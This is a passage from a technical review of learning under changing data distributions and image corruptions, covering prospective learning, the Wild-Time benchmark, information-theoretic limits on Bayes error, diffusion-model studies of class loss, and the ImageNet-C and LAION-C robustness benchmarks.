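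De Silva and colleagues simulated learners with different amounts of prior knowledge about this process. One was given the constraint that the two probabilities add up to 1, another was not, and a third also had to detect that the distribution changes at every step. All three approached the 20% error, but learners with less prior knowledge needed more samples.

The other example is a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the next label depends only on the current one. The label stays the same with probability 0.1 and switches with probability 0.9. If the last known label is 0, the best guess for the next step is 1, with a 10% chance of error. Two steps ahead the best guess is 0 again, but now the chance of error is 18%, because the chain may have failed to switch once. In general, the lowest possible error n steps ahead is

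½ · (1 − 0.8ⁿ),

which is about 24% at three steps and 45% at ten. Over an infinite future the average is 50%, even for someone who knows the switching probability exactly.

Discounting gives more weight to the near future. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next step has a weight of 0.1, the one after it 0.09, then 0.081, and so on. The lowest possible risk becomes

½ − ½ · (0.1 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.357.

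An error of 50% therefore has different causes in the two examples. With the alternating labels, it is 30 points above the Bayes risk, and the learner could remove that excess by keeping track of time. With the undiscounted chain, it equals the Bayes risk, so no learner could do better. Likewise, if a random draw decides the next corruption in a stream of images, no learner can prepare for that specific corruption.

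The undiscounted chain also shows why both definitions are needed. Random guessing achieves the Bayes risk, so the chain is strongly learnable in a trivial sense, but it is not weakly learnable because no predictor does better than chance.

The learner's error also depends on the data it receives. If it received each label before predicting the next, its error on the chain would be 10%. A benchmark for continuing shifts therefore has to specify how far ahead a method must predict and when it receives new labels.

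### When past data are enough

Empirical risk minimization, the usual way to train a model, chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on past data. If the learner can choose only one fixed predictor, this method can fail completely or partly on a process that changes over time. De Silva and colleagues construct an example of each. In the first, all labels flip at every step, so a fixed predictor never beats chance. In the second, only one of three equally common inputs has a label that flips. When the labels contain no noise, a fixed predictor can get the other two right and is wrong about the third half the time. Its error is one sixth, compared with one half for guessing and zero for a predictor that uses time.

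Prospective empirical risk minimization chooses among whole sequences of predictors instead. It scores each sequence on the past, using predictor h_s for the example from time s. De Silva and colleagues prove that this method is a strong prospective learner for a finite family of processes under two assumptions:

- **Consistency.** There is a growing series of classes of sequences, H₁ ⊆ H₂ ⊆ …, and the lowest risk within H_t approaches the Bayes risk as t increases.
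- **Uniform concentration.** The loss of a sequence on past data approximates its future loss, for all sequences in H_t at once. The expected value of the largest gap is at most γ_t, which shrinks to zero.

(The past loss in the theorem is the largest of several running averages, taken up to different times.)

The theorem relies heavily on the second assumption, which lets the data change but requires the past to become a reliable guide to how each sequence will perform later. Restricting the theorem to a finite family also matters. Suppose the alternating labels might stop alternating at any date. Then there are infinitely many possible processes, and on every date the data so far fit both a world in which the alternation continues and one in which it has just ended. The two-worlds argument applies again, so no learner can be sure of coming close to the Bayes risk in both.

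De Silva and colleagues also show that suitable classes exist whenever some countable collection of sequences comes arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk. This covers many processes that repeat with a bounded period, even if the learner doesn't know the period. For a known period, the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to the period, but the general theorem gives no such bound.

### Experiments with changing labels

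In practice, a network can represent a whole sequence of predictors if it receives the time as an extra input. De Silva and colleagues encoded time as 50 numbers, the sines and cosines of t at 25 frequencies. They compared such networks with three methods that ignore time when they predict:

- Follow-the-Leader trains on all past data together.
- Online gradient descent updates the network at each step, using the last eight samples.
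- Bayesian gradient descent is a continual learning method, meaning that it learns from a stream while trying to retain earlier knowledge. It doesn't need to know when the task changes.

The simplest stream had numbers as inputs. The label was the sign of the number for 20 steps, the opposite sign for the next 20, and so on. As before, no fixed predictor can beat the chance level of 50% over the long run. The network with time as an input approached zero error.

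For the image streams, De Silva and colleagues divided the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 into four overlapping tasks and renumbered the labels within each:

| Task | Classes shown | Labels | Error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 80% |
| 2 | 4–7 | 1–4 | 75% |
| 3 | 6–9 | 1–4 | 75% |
| 4 | 8–10 | 1–3 | 66.7% |

The task changed every ten steps in a fixed cycle. A picture from class 4 had label 4 during task 1 and label 1 during task 2, so the labelling rule itself changed. The researchers generated 50,000 samples per stream, trained each learner on the first part and measured its error on the rest. Random guessing gives an average error of 74.2%. The networks with a time input approached the Bayes risk on both datasets, while the other three methods had much higher error.

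Methods that ignore time can do better than chance on the image streams, because some classes always keep the same label. If the classes within each task are equally common, such a method could get its error as low as 35% by recognising every picture. The streams are therefore weakly learnable without information about time, but reaching the Bayes risk requires it.

The comparison also puts the two online methods at a disadvantage. They normally keep updating as new labels arrive, but here the researchers froze each predictor and used it for all future data. The results show the value of modelling the schedule, but not how quickly these methods recover after a switch.

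Further experiments varied how predictable the stream was. In one, a Markov chain chose between two tasks, with a 0.1 probability of staying on the same task. The network with a time input and Follow-the-Leader both approached the Bayes risk, because knowing the time did not help predict the distant future. The researchers then reset the chain to the first task every ten steps. Knowing the time now helped, and only the network with a time input approached the Bayes risk.

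An unsuitable design can increase error even on a predictable stream. On CIFAR-10, feeding the encoded time in with the image instead of adding it after the convolutional layers raised the error by almost 20 points. The theorem applies to an ideal minimizer over suitable classes, and a trained network may perform much worse.

### Choosing the right representation of time

*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai et al., 2025) tested how much the encoding of time matters. On a stream that alternated between two tasks, a network that received sines and cosines of time did best. On another stream, the inputs and the boundary between the classes moved steadily in one direction, so every step brought a new task. A network that received powers of time (t, t², t³, ...) did best on this stream, but the same encoding performed poorly on the alternating one.

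Choosing a suitable encoding means assuming what form the change takes. The builder of a stream knows that form, but a learner facing real data has to infer it, and a short record may fit both a slow cycle and a steady trend.

Learning was less sensitive to irregular data, and the network still did well when some time steps had no samples and others had several. Roughly 250 samples were enough when the network could revisit old data, but it needed nearly ten times as many when it trained on each sample only once, as it arrived. Decision trees with a time input also approached the Bayes risk, faster than the neural network did.

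A second follow-up, *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025), extends the theory to learners whose actions affect what they observe next. In its test, an agent moves along a track of seven cells to collect rewards that alternate between two places. Standard reinforcement learning methods reached the best strategy only when given time as an input, and even then they needed orders of magnitude more experience than the prospective method. The environment is deterministic and periodic, so the future is again predictable by design.

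### Shifts in real records

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from records that changed over time without a schedule set by a designer. Its five datasets are American high school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013, satellite images, hospital records, HuffPost headlines and the titles of research preprints. The hospital records are used for two tasks, predicting readmission within 15 days and predicting death in hospital. Models are trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

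Yao and colleagues selected datasets with gradual shifts and a substantial drop in performance, and rejected one on drug binding because its drop was too sudden. Gradual change makes next year's data likely to resemble this year's, but it doesn't guarantee that the change follows a lasting pattern. Yao and colleagues also tried several dates for dividing past from future and chose the one with the largest drop, so the drops are larger than a typical date would give.

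They compared ordinary training with four continual learning methods. Fine-tuning keeps training on new data, EWC and SI limit changes to parameters that mattered earlier, and A-GEM stores old examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent, except for mortality, which is measured by the area under the ROC curve, where random ranking scores 50. The last column shows a control trained on data from all years, including the later ones.

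| Task | Ordinary training, same period | Ordinary training, later years | Continual methods, later years | Training on all years, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 | 79.5 | 78.7–82.0 | 94.6 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.0–44.3 | 57.8 |
| Readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2–66.4 | 57.2 |
| Mortality | 90.9 | 72.9 | 61.8–63.4 | 91.0 |
| Headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.4–70.5 | 78.1 |
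| Preprint titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.2–50.4 | 52.1 |

Continual methods did better than ordinary training on preprint titles and readmission, and worse on satellite images and mortality. Yao and colleagues attribute the gains to more gradual shifts in the first two tasks, since training in chronological order favours the most recent years. Continual methods are mostly designed to prevent forgetting, which is of limited use for predicting the future. None of the 13 approaches Yao and colleagues tested was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

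These results don't establish whether the shifts are predictable, because none of the tested methods took an example's date as input and extrapolated from it, as prospective learning does. De Silva and colleagues leave open which real applications would benefit from prospective learning.

The control suggests that most of the later examples were solvable, because training on all years recovered most of the lost performance on every task except readmission. However, the later test sets contain every example from their years, so they probably overlap with the merged training data, and memorisation may explain part of the recovery. On readmission, the control scored below ordinary training, so it provides no evidence that a better result was possible.

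### Separating outdated models from harder data

*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies a reweighting method to features from Wild-Time's networks trained on the Yearbook portraits. It reports that random shifts remain important even after other methods have dealt with the main changes.

*Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) argues that accuracy can fall either because a model is out of date or because the newer data are harder. Its Temporal Adaptation Score divides a model's average accuracy over the following years by the average accuracy of models trained on each of those years. In the Yearbook data, one model's accuracy around 1970 fell from about 99% on its own period to 77% on later years, but its adaptation score was about 90%. Models trained on the later years must therefore have reached only about 86%, so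 more than half of the 22-point drop would have remained after retraining.

Wild-Time's control is compatible with this. Training on all years raised average Yearbook accuracy to 94.6%, but accuracy in the worst year was only 78.6%. Outdated training data can explain most of the average drop, even though some years are much harder than others.

On the satellite images, Iovine and colleagues obtained a different ranking from Wild-Time's:

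| Method | Accuracy, later years | Adaptation score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.7% | 74.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 27.1% | 75.9% |
| SI | 26.8% | 80.1% |
| A-GEM | 6.9% | 42.9% |

Fine-tuning and SI now beat ordinary training, though neither did in Wild-Time's main test. One likely reason is that each ordinary model here trained on a single year, while in the main test it trained on all the earlier years at once. On Yearbook, ordinary training and the continual methods all had average adaptation scores between 96% and 97%.

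In the adaptation score, Iovine and colleagues treat the retrained model as the best achievable, but its error is only an upper limit on the Bayes error. A method that learns poorly from every year is also compared with a weaker retrained model, which can raise its score. SI, for example, has a higher adaptation score than fine-tuning despite slightly lower accuracy on later years. Using the best retrained model from any method as a common reference would remove this advantage, but it would still require labels from the years being predicted.

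## How corruption removes the information a classifier needs

The error of a retrained model is an upper bound on the Bayes error. Information theory gives lower bounds that hold for every classifier and depend on how much information about the label remains in the corrupted image.

### Processing cannot add information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. With K equally common classes, the uncertainty about a picture's label is log₂ K bits before anyone sees the picture. That is 3.32 bits for ten classes and 9.97 bits for 1,000. Let Y be the label and Z the corrupted picture. The uncertainty that remains after seeing Z is the conditional entropy

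H(Y | Z) = −E[Σ P(y | Z) · log₂ P(y | Z)],

where the sum runs over the labels y and the average E over the pictures. For example, a picture that is a wolf with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3 leaves 0.88 bits. The mutual information, I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z), is the amount by which the picture reduces the uncertainty.

Suppose a program g denoises, sharpens or otherwise processes Z without access to the label or the clean original. The data processing inequality states that

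I(Y; g(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z).

The two sides are equal if g is reversible, as the secret pixel shuffle is. A similar inequality holds for errors. Any classifier of g(Z) becomes a classifier of Z when g is applied first, so the lowest possible error on Z cannot be higher than the lowest possible error on g(Z).

Denoising can still raise a network's accuracy, but only if the network was using the information in Z poorly. A denoiser trained on a million photographs contains general knowledge about photographs, but the Bayes error already assumes that knowledge. If it turns static into a sharp picture of a frog, the frog may come entirely from the denoiser's training data.

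### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality turns the remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For any classifier with error rate e,

H(Y | Z) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). To see why, imagine telling the true label to someone who already has the classifier's answer. Stating whether the answer is right takes h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, picking out the true label from the other K − 1 takes at most log₂(K − 1) more.

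Since h(e) is never more than 1, a simpler form follows for K equally common classes:

e ≥ 1 − (I(Y; Z) + 1) / log₂ K.

If 2 bits of label information remain, the error with 1,000 classes is at least 1 − 3/9.97, or about 70% (71% from the full inequality). With ten classes, the minimum is only 10% (19% from the full inequality). The same amount of remaining information can therefore rule out high accuracy on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

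The actual error may be much higher than the minimum. If the 2 bits reveal only which quarter of the 1,000 classes a picture belongs to, 250 candidates remain and the error is 99.6%. If instead a fifth of the pictures stay perfectly clear and the rest turn blank, about 2 bits still remain on average, but the error is about 80%.

Fano's inequality also gives a lower bound on how much information about the label images must contain for a classifier to reach a given accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.1% on clean ImageNet images implies that they contain at least 6.8 bits on average, and its accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet-C implies at least 2.9 bits.

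### A worked example with noise

For simple classes, the Bayes error has an exact formula. Suppose there are two equally common classes and each picture has n pixels. At each pixel, one class is brighter than mid-grey by a fixed amount a and the other is darker by the same amount. The corruption adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel.

A single pixel is almost useless if s is much larger than a. The best classifier adds up the evidence from all of them, counting each pixel as a vote for the class that is brighter there, weighted by how far the pixel lies from mid-grey. The signal in this sum grows in proportion to n, but the noise grows only in proportion to √n because random deviations partly cancel. The result is

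Bayes error = Q(a√n / s),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, derive the distribution behind this formula, which is that of the log-odds. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the true class's probability to the other's. For Gaussian classes they have mean λ/2 and variance λ, where λ is the squared distance between the class centres divided by the noise variance, here 4a²n/s². The best classifier is wrong when the log-odds are negative, which happens with probability Q(√λ/2) = Q(a√n/s).

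On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, let a be 0.05. The Bayes error then depends strongly on resolution:

| Noise s | 32×32 pixels | 224×224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 46% | 24% |

Noise with s = 4 is four times the range from black to white, and a picture of either size would look like static. Yet a classifier can still identify the class of the larger picture almost perfectly. The larger picture has 49 times as many pixels, so it takes seven times as much noise to produce the same error. A noise level that makes a CIFAR-10 task nearly impossible may therefore leave an ImageNet task solvable.

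Enlarging a small image before adding noise preserves more of its information, because each original pixel then has many copies with independent noise. By the data processing inequality, enlarging the image after adding noise cannot recover the lost information.

More classes make the task harder. At 224×224 pixels and s = 4, the error is 0.3% for the two classes in the example, but it would be about 25% for 1,000 classes if every pair were as far apart as those two. The limit on accuracy therefore depends on the resolution and the number of classes as well as the noise.

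The model leaves out much of what makes photographs difficult:

- Objects often fill only part of a picture. If the two classes differ at only a tenth of the pixels, the error at 224×224 and s = 4 rises from 0.3% to about 19%.
- Pictures of one class vary in pose and lighting, and such variation affects many pixels together. Suppose the classes differ only in overall brightness, and lighting shifts each whole picture by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error can then never fall below Q(1), or 16%, at any resolution.
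- The best classifier knows the class patterns exactly, while a real learner has to estimate them from examples.

The formula also assumes that pixels can take any value, including ones far below black or above white.

### Which corruptions are reversible

A corruption removes no information if some procedure can recover the clean image exactly. Most benchmark corruptions do remove information, some because the operation itself can't be reversed and others only because of how computers store images.

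Nobody can subtract random noise without knowing its values. Clipping the noisy image removes more information by setting every value below black to black and every value above white to white. In the two-class example with s = 4, clipping changes about 90% of the pixels. But even if every pixel became pure black or pure white, the error at 224×224 would rise only from 0.3% to about 1.3%, because pixels that are brighter in the true class would still turn white slightly more often.

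Blur can permanently remove fine patterns when the blurred image is rounded. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels makes stripes that repeat every 16 pixels about 3.4 times weaker, and stripes that repeat every 4 pixels about 370 million times weaker. With exact arithmetic, a program could amplify both patterns back to their original strength. But ordinary image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding erases the finer stripes even if they started with a strength of 100 levels, because the blur shrinks them to less than a millionth of a level.

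Some blurs are irreversible even without rounding. For example, a plain average over eight neighbouring pixels in a row completely cancels stripes that repeat every eight pixels, except near the edges of the picture.

Contrast reduction moves every pixel towards an average grey by the same factor, so stretching the values again reverses it. Rounding the result causes the loss of information. At 5% contrast, only about 13 of the 256 brightness levels remain. Below about 0.4%, at most two neighbouring levels remain, and the picture may become uniform grey. If a benchmark passes the unrounded values to the network, even very low contrast removes almost no information.

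Occlusion deletes the pixels it covers, and no procedure can recover them from the file. An inpainting program can fill the gap plausibly, but that adds no information about the label. The effect on the Bayes error depends on what remains visible. A patch over a fox's body, for example, may leave the head in view. If patches hide the whole object in 20% of pictures and the background gives no clue, the Bayes error with 1,000 classes is at least about 20%.

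Pixelating a 224×224 picture in 16×16 blocks replaces each block with its average colour, leaving 196 colour values. Many different pictures share the same averages, so pixelation is irreversible, but whether it removes information about the label depends on the scale of the class differences. A difference that is constant within each block survives. If the two classes differ only by a fine checkerboard pattern, their averages are identical and the Bayes error rises to 50%.

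A corruption can remove most of the information in a photograph and still leave its class recognisable. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that most of the information in images is perceptual detail, which is largely the same across classes and disappears with the first few steps of added noise. The number of bits lost is therefore a poor measure of how much harder classification has become. The paper's experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 200-class version of ImageNet with 64×64 images.

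### Estimates from human labels

Researchers can estimate a photograph's label probabilities by asking many people to label it and using the shares of their votes. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses these probabilities to estimate the Bayes error for tasks with two classes, by averaging the smaller of the two label probabilities over all photographs. If 49 of 50 people label a photograph an animal and one labels it an artifact, the smaller probability is 0.02.

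If the exact probabilities are known for 10,000 pictures, the estimate has a 95% chance of being within 0.7 percentage points of the true value. Vote shares are less reliable because fifty people rarely split exactly evenly, even on a picture whose true probabilities are 50% each. The smaller share averages about 44%, so the estimate comes out too low. Ishida and colleagues prove that this bias is at most about 41 percentage points for 10,000 pictures with 50 votes each, but the actual bias is probably much smaller.

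They split the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST into two classes, one with five types of clothing such as shirts, coats and dresses and the other with the remaining five categories, and estimated a Bayes error of 3.478%. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had an error of 3.852% on labels drawn from the same votes. If that estimate is right, a better classifier could reduce the error by less than half a percentage point.

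Ishida and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups in four different ways, such as animals and artifacts. In all four cases, a Vision Transformer's error was below the estimated Bayes error, which is impossible if both numbers are for the same task. Overfitting to the test set did not fully explain the gap, because the error was still too low on a newly collected test set.

The original CIFAR-10 labels began as search terms for full-size pictures, and people later filtered out mistakes. The votes used for the estimate came from about 50 people per picture, who saw only the reduced 32×32 versions and had to choose among ten classes. Their greater uncertainty inflated the estimate. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from these votes, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly higher.

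The same problem would be worse for corrupted images. People would have to guess the class of a shuffled picture, so the Bayes error estimated from their votes would be near 50% for two classes, even though shuffling does not change the true Bayes error. Votes measure the information that people can use, and a classifier may be able to use more.

Calibrated probabilities can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the pictures given a 70% probability of being wolves are wolves. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives a simple example with two classes that are equally common and perfectly distinguishable. Assigning a probability of 50% to every picture is then perfectly calibrated, but the resulting estimate of the Bayes error is 50% when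 the true value is zero.

### Bounds from convolving the data with noise

Adding independent noise to every input convolves the data distribution with the noise distribution, spreading each point's probability over its surroundings. Zhang and Sun (2024) prove in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that this can never lower the Bayes error. The best classifier can choose a label for each clean input separately, but once noise is added, it must choose one label for all the clean inputs that could have produced the same noisy input.

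They calculated the effect on two artificial datasets, each with two classes and two-dimensional inputs, by spreading each point evenly over a square that extends 0.15 from it along each axis. On Moons, two interlocking crescents, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24%. On Chan, whose density has sharper changes, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%. The same noise can therefore raise the error by very different amounts, depending on how finely the classes interlock.

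Zhang and Sun's upper limit of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 applies to certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof guarantees the right answer under every possible change of up to 2/255 per pixel. An image counts as a failure if a single change causes a wrong answer, even if the classifier handles nearly all the other changes correctly. The figure is not a limit on accuracy under random noise, which is barely visible at that size. In a companion paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), they allow a small share of the changes to alter the answer, and the upper limit rises as that share increases.

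The CIFAR-10 figure also relies on kernel density estimation, which approximates a distribution by placing a small bump of probability on each known example. In 3,072 dimensions, even 50,000 examples are sparse, so the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the shape of the bumps. The best certified accuracy that Zhang and Sun cite for 2023 is 62.84%, which is consistent with the limit but doesn't confirm it.

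They acknowledge the objection that classes in real image datasets may be well separated, which would make the Bayes error matter less. They reply that taking and compressing photographs loses information, and that people disagreed on the labels for over a third of CIFAR-10 images. But these same labels led to an overestimate of the Bayes error in Ishida's experiment.

### When diffusion models lose an image's class

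Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, offer a way to study class information in natural images at many noise levels. During training, a fixed process gradually replaces a picture x₀ with noise:

x_t = √A_t · x₀ + √(1 − A_t) · noise.

As the diffusion process adds noise over T steps, A_t falls from 1 to almost 0, and the model learns to reverse the process. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to images up to a chosen step, then ran the process backward to generate new clean images. They used 256×256-pixel ImageNet images and a model with 1,000 steps that received no class labels.

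With little noise, only details such as a leopard's eyes changed. Around step 500, the class changed abruptly, though some details survived. In one example, the headlights of a car became the armrests of a sofa.

To measure the change, they fed 10,000 original pictures and their regenerated versions to ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and compared its internal signals. The similarity of the final class scores dropped sharply around the midpoint, while signals in the early layers, which respond to local details, changed smoothly. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, used a different ImageNet model, with 344 starting pictures and 128 regenerations of each. Changes in different parts of the picture were most strongly linked at 60–70% of the steps, where the class changed. This range is not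 directly comparable with the earlier midpoint, because the amount of noise at each step depends on how quickly A_t falls.

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the sudden change with an artificial grammar. A class expands into s features, each of these into s smaller ones, and so on down to the visible symbols. Only a fraction f of all possible groups of s symbols are valid, so an intact neighbour can help to correct a damaged symbol. If p is the probability assigned to the correct symbol at one level, then with a large alphabet the probability one level up is approximately

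pˢ / (pˢ + f(1 − pˢ)).

For s = 2 and f = 0.25, a starting value of 0.5 rises to 0.57 and then 0.66, and approaches certainty after many levels. A starting value of 0.25 falls to 0.21 and then 0.16, and the class disappears. A threshold between starting values that rise and those that fall exists when s · f is below 1. The optimal reconstruction is known exactly in this model, so the threshold reflects a loss of information rather than a weak network.

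The experiment on photographs measures how often a regenerated image keeps its class, which is slightly different from the Bayes error. Regenerating an image draws a class at random according to the probabilities that remain after corruption, while the best classifier always picks the most probable class. For the picture that is a wolf with probability 0.7, the best guess is right 70% of the time, but a regenerated image has the original's class only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If a perfect diffusion model preserves the class with probability q, the best possible accuracy is between q and √q. For example, if 10% of regenerated images keep their class, the best possible accuracy is between 10% and 32%. A real diffusion model is imperfect and may lose the class even when the corrupted image still contains some information about it.

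In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) use the variance of the data to predict when noise erases an image's class. In their process, the signal's variance shrinks by a factor of e^(−2t) while the noise variance approaches 1. The class disappears around t = ½ log Λ, where Λ is the data's variance along the direction of greatest variation. At that time, even the strongest pattern in the data is about as weak as the noise. To test the prediction, they made two copies of a partly denoised image, finished denoising each one independently and recorded how often both ended in the same class. The prediction fitted the results well on several datasets, including pandas and seashores from ImageNet. These tests involved two classes, and with 1,000 classes some distinctions may depend on much weaker patterns.

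How sudden the loss appears also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. The 2026 analysis by Handke and colleagues shows that, for simple Gaussian classes, the transition sharpens with more pixels when plotted against time, if the signal fades exponentially. If the axis is instead the standard deviation of the noise, the transition stays spread out. In the two-class example at 224×224 pixels, the error rises gradually, from 0.3% to 24% as s increases from 4 to 16.

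Some classes take more noise to hide than others. *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (Handke, Koulischer and colleagues, 2025) estimated the conditional entropy of the label at each noise level on CIFAR-10, and found that contrasting pairs such as deer and cars remain distinguishable under more noise than similar pairs. On 512×512 ImageNet images, the 2026 study found that tiger sharks lose their class information at higher noise levels than paintbrushes, probably because coarse shapes and colours identify the sharks. A single noise setting can therefore make some classes unrecognisable while hardly affecting others.

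Both studies compare how well a model removes noise with and without knowing the class, and update the class probabilities after each step. The estimates require accurate noise predictions at every level. When comparing one class with all the others, the researchers also use the model without class information to represent the other classes. This approximation works better when there are many classes. The results are entropies, each of which corresponds to a range of error rates. For two equally common classes, a remaining uncertainty of 0.5 bits corresponds to a Bayes error between 11% and 25%.

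## Training on the corruption to test whether the task can be solved

Training a model on a corrupted task is a direct way to find out whether the task can be solved. Researchers apply the corruption to labelled training images, train a network on them and measure its accuracy on new images with the same corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training for models that compete on ImageNet-C, but a designer can use it to check the benchmark itself.

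The trained network's accuracy on the new images is a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, apart from sampling error. For 4,000 test images and an accuracy of 50%, that error is about 0.8 percentage points. The photographs and any random elements, such as the noise values, have to be new because the network could otherwise score well by memorising them.

A low score after training on the corruption does not prove that the task is unsolvable. The network may be unsuited to the task, as ResNet-50 was to shuffled pictures, or it may have been trained too briefly or on too few images.

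A high score after training on the corruption shows that the task can be solved, but not that a network can learn the shift from the data a benchmark allows. For example, a network can score well when trained on images whose pixels were shuffled with a secret key, even though unshuffled images give a network little basis for learning that key.

### Networks trained on one distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) made early and extensive use of this control in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. They collected 82,880 answers from people in twelve experiments, most with five or six observers each. Observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing of it.

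Three networks trained on ordinary photographs were less accurate than people on most distortions. On pictures with strong uniform noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel, ResNet-152 predicted "bottle" almost every time.

The researchers then trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Where human data existed for comparison, each network beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. The distorted images therefore contained more usable information than people had extracted, and a standard network could learn to use it.

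The training did not transfer well to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored near chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. The two look similar to people. One network trained on eight types of image had high accuracy on all eight, but only 11–14% on a type of noise left out of its training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, which Geirhos and colleagues call "a lower bound on the achievable performance", so lost information cannot explain the 11–14%.

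These comparisons used intermediate strengths, so they don't show whether the strongest distortions were solvable. A single control score also shouldn't be read as an upper limit on accuracy, because accuracy on uniform noise improved when the researchers trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes a similar lack of transfer for ImageNet-C, where training on the benchmark's corruptions can overfit a network to specific types. A high control score is therefore evidence about one corruption, not general robustness.

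### Why ImageNet-C is no longer unfamiliar

ImageNet-C was designed for networks trained on clean ImageNet pictures. Many newer models learn from enormous, largely unfiltered collections of web images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that these collections are so varied that they may include the test domain.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one of these collections, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. A web-trained model may therefore score highly on ImageNet-C because it is robust to new corruptions, or only because it was trained on similar ones.

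Their replacement, LAION-C, uses artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur even on the web. To check this, they computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the distributions of a network's features on two sets of images. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also scored lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes.

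Neither comparison rules out the possibility that the distortions destroy the information needed to label the images. Uniform grey images, for example, would also be far from ordinary web images, and every model would fail on them.

### The distortions and their levels

The benchmark has 16 classes, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, with 273 ImageNet validation pictures in each. Li and colleagues removed pictures that could belong to more than one class. They applied six distortions, each at five levels, to produce 131,040 test images.

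| Distortion | Effect | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a picture patch of similar average colour | Tile size 4 | Tile size 28 |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions, shifted by 8% of the width | 20 regions, shifted by 200% |
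| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14×14 grid | Change of 50 | Change of 150–255 |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with 16×16-pixel patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |

Li and colleagues set the top level of each distortion so that either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized Vision Transformer, would score at chance. They chose the other levels so that accuracy would decline gradually. Chance-level accuracy for one of them doesn't show whether the task can be solved at the top level, so the design needs a separate check.

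### Fine-tuning a model on LAION-C

For that check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Huge, a large Vision Transformer already trained on web images and ImageNet, on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with LAION-C's distortions applied. The test images came from the validation set, so the model had not trained on them.

| Distortion | Average before | Average after | Level 5 before | Level 5 after |
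|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 47.1% | 93.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 56.6% | 92.5% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 6.3% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 8.1% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the undistorted pictures hardly changed, falling from 99.8% to 99.2%.

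Some of the published averages disagree with the results for individual levels. Before fine-tuning, the five levels of Geometric Shapes average 12.3%, but the published average is 64.4%. The Stickers levels average 45.4% before fine-tuning and 61.0% after, but the published averages are 24.6% and 67.4%. The other rows agree to within about 1.5 points.

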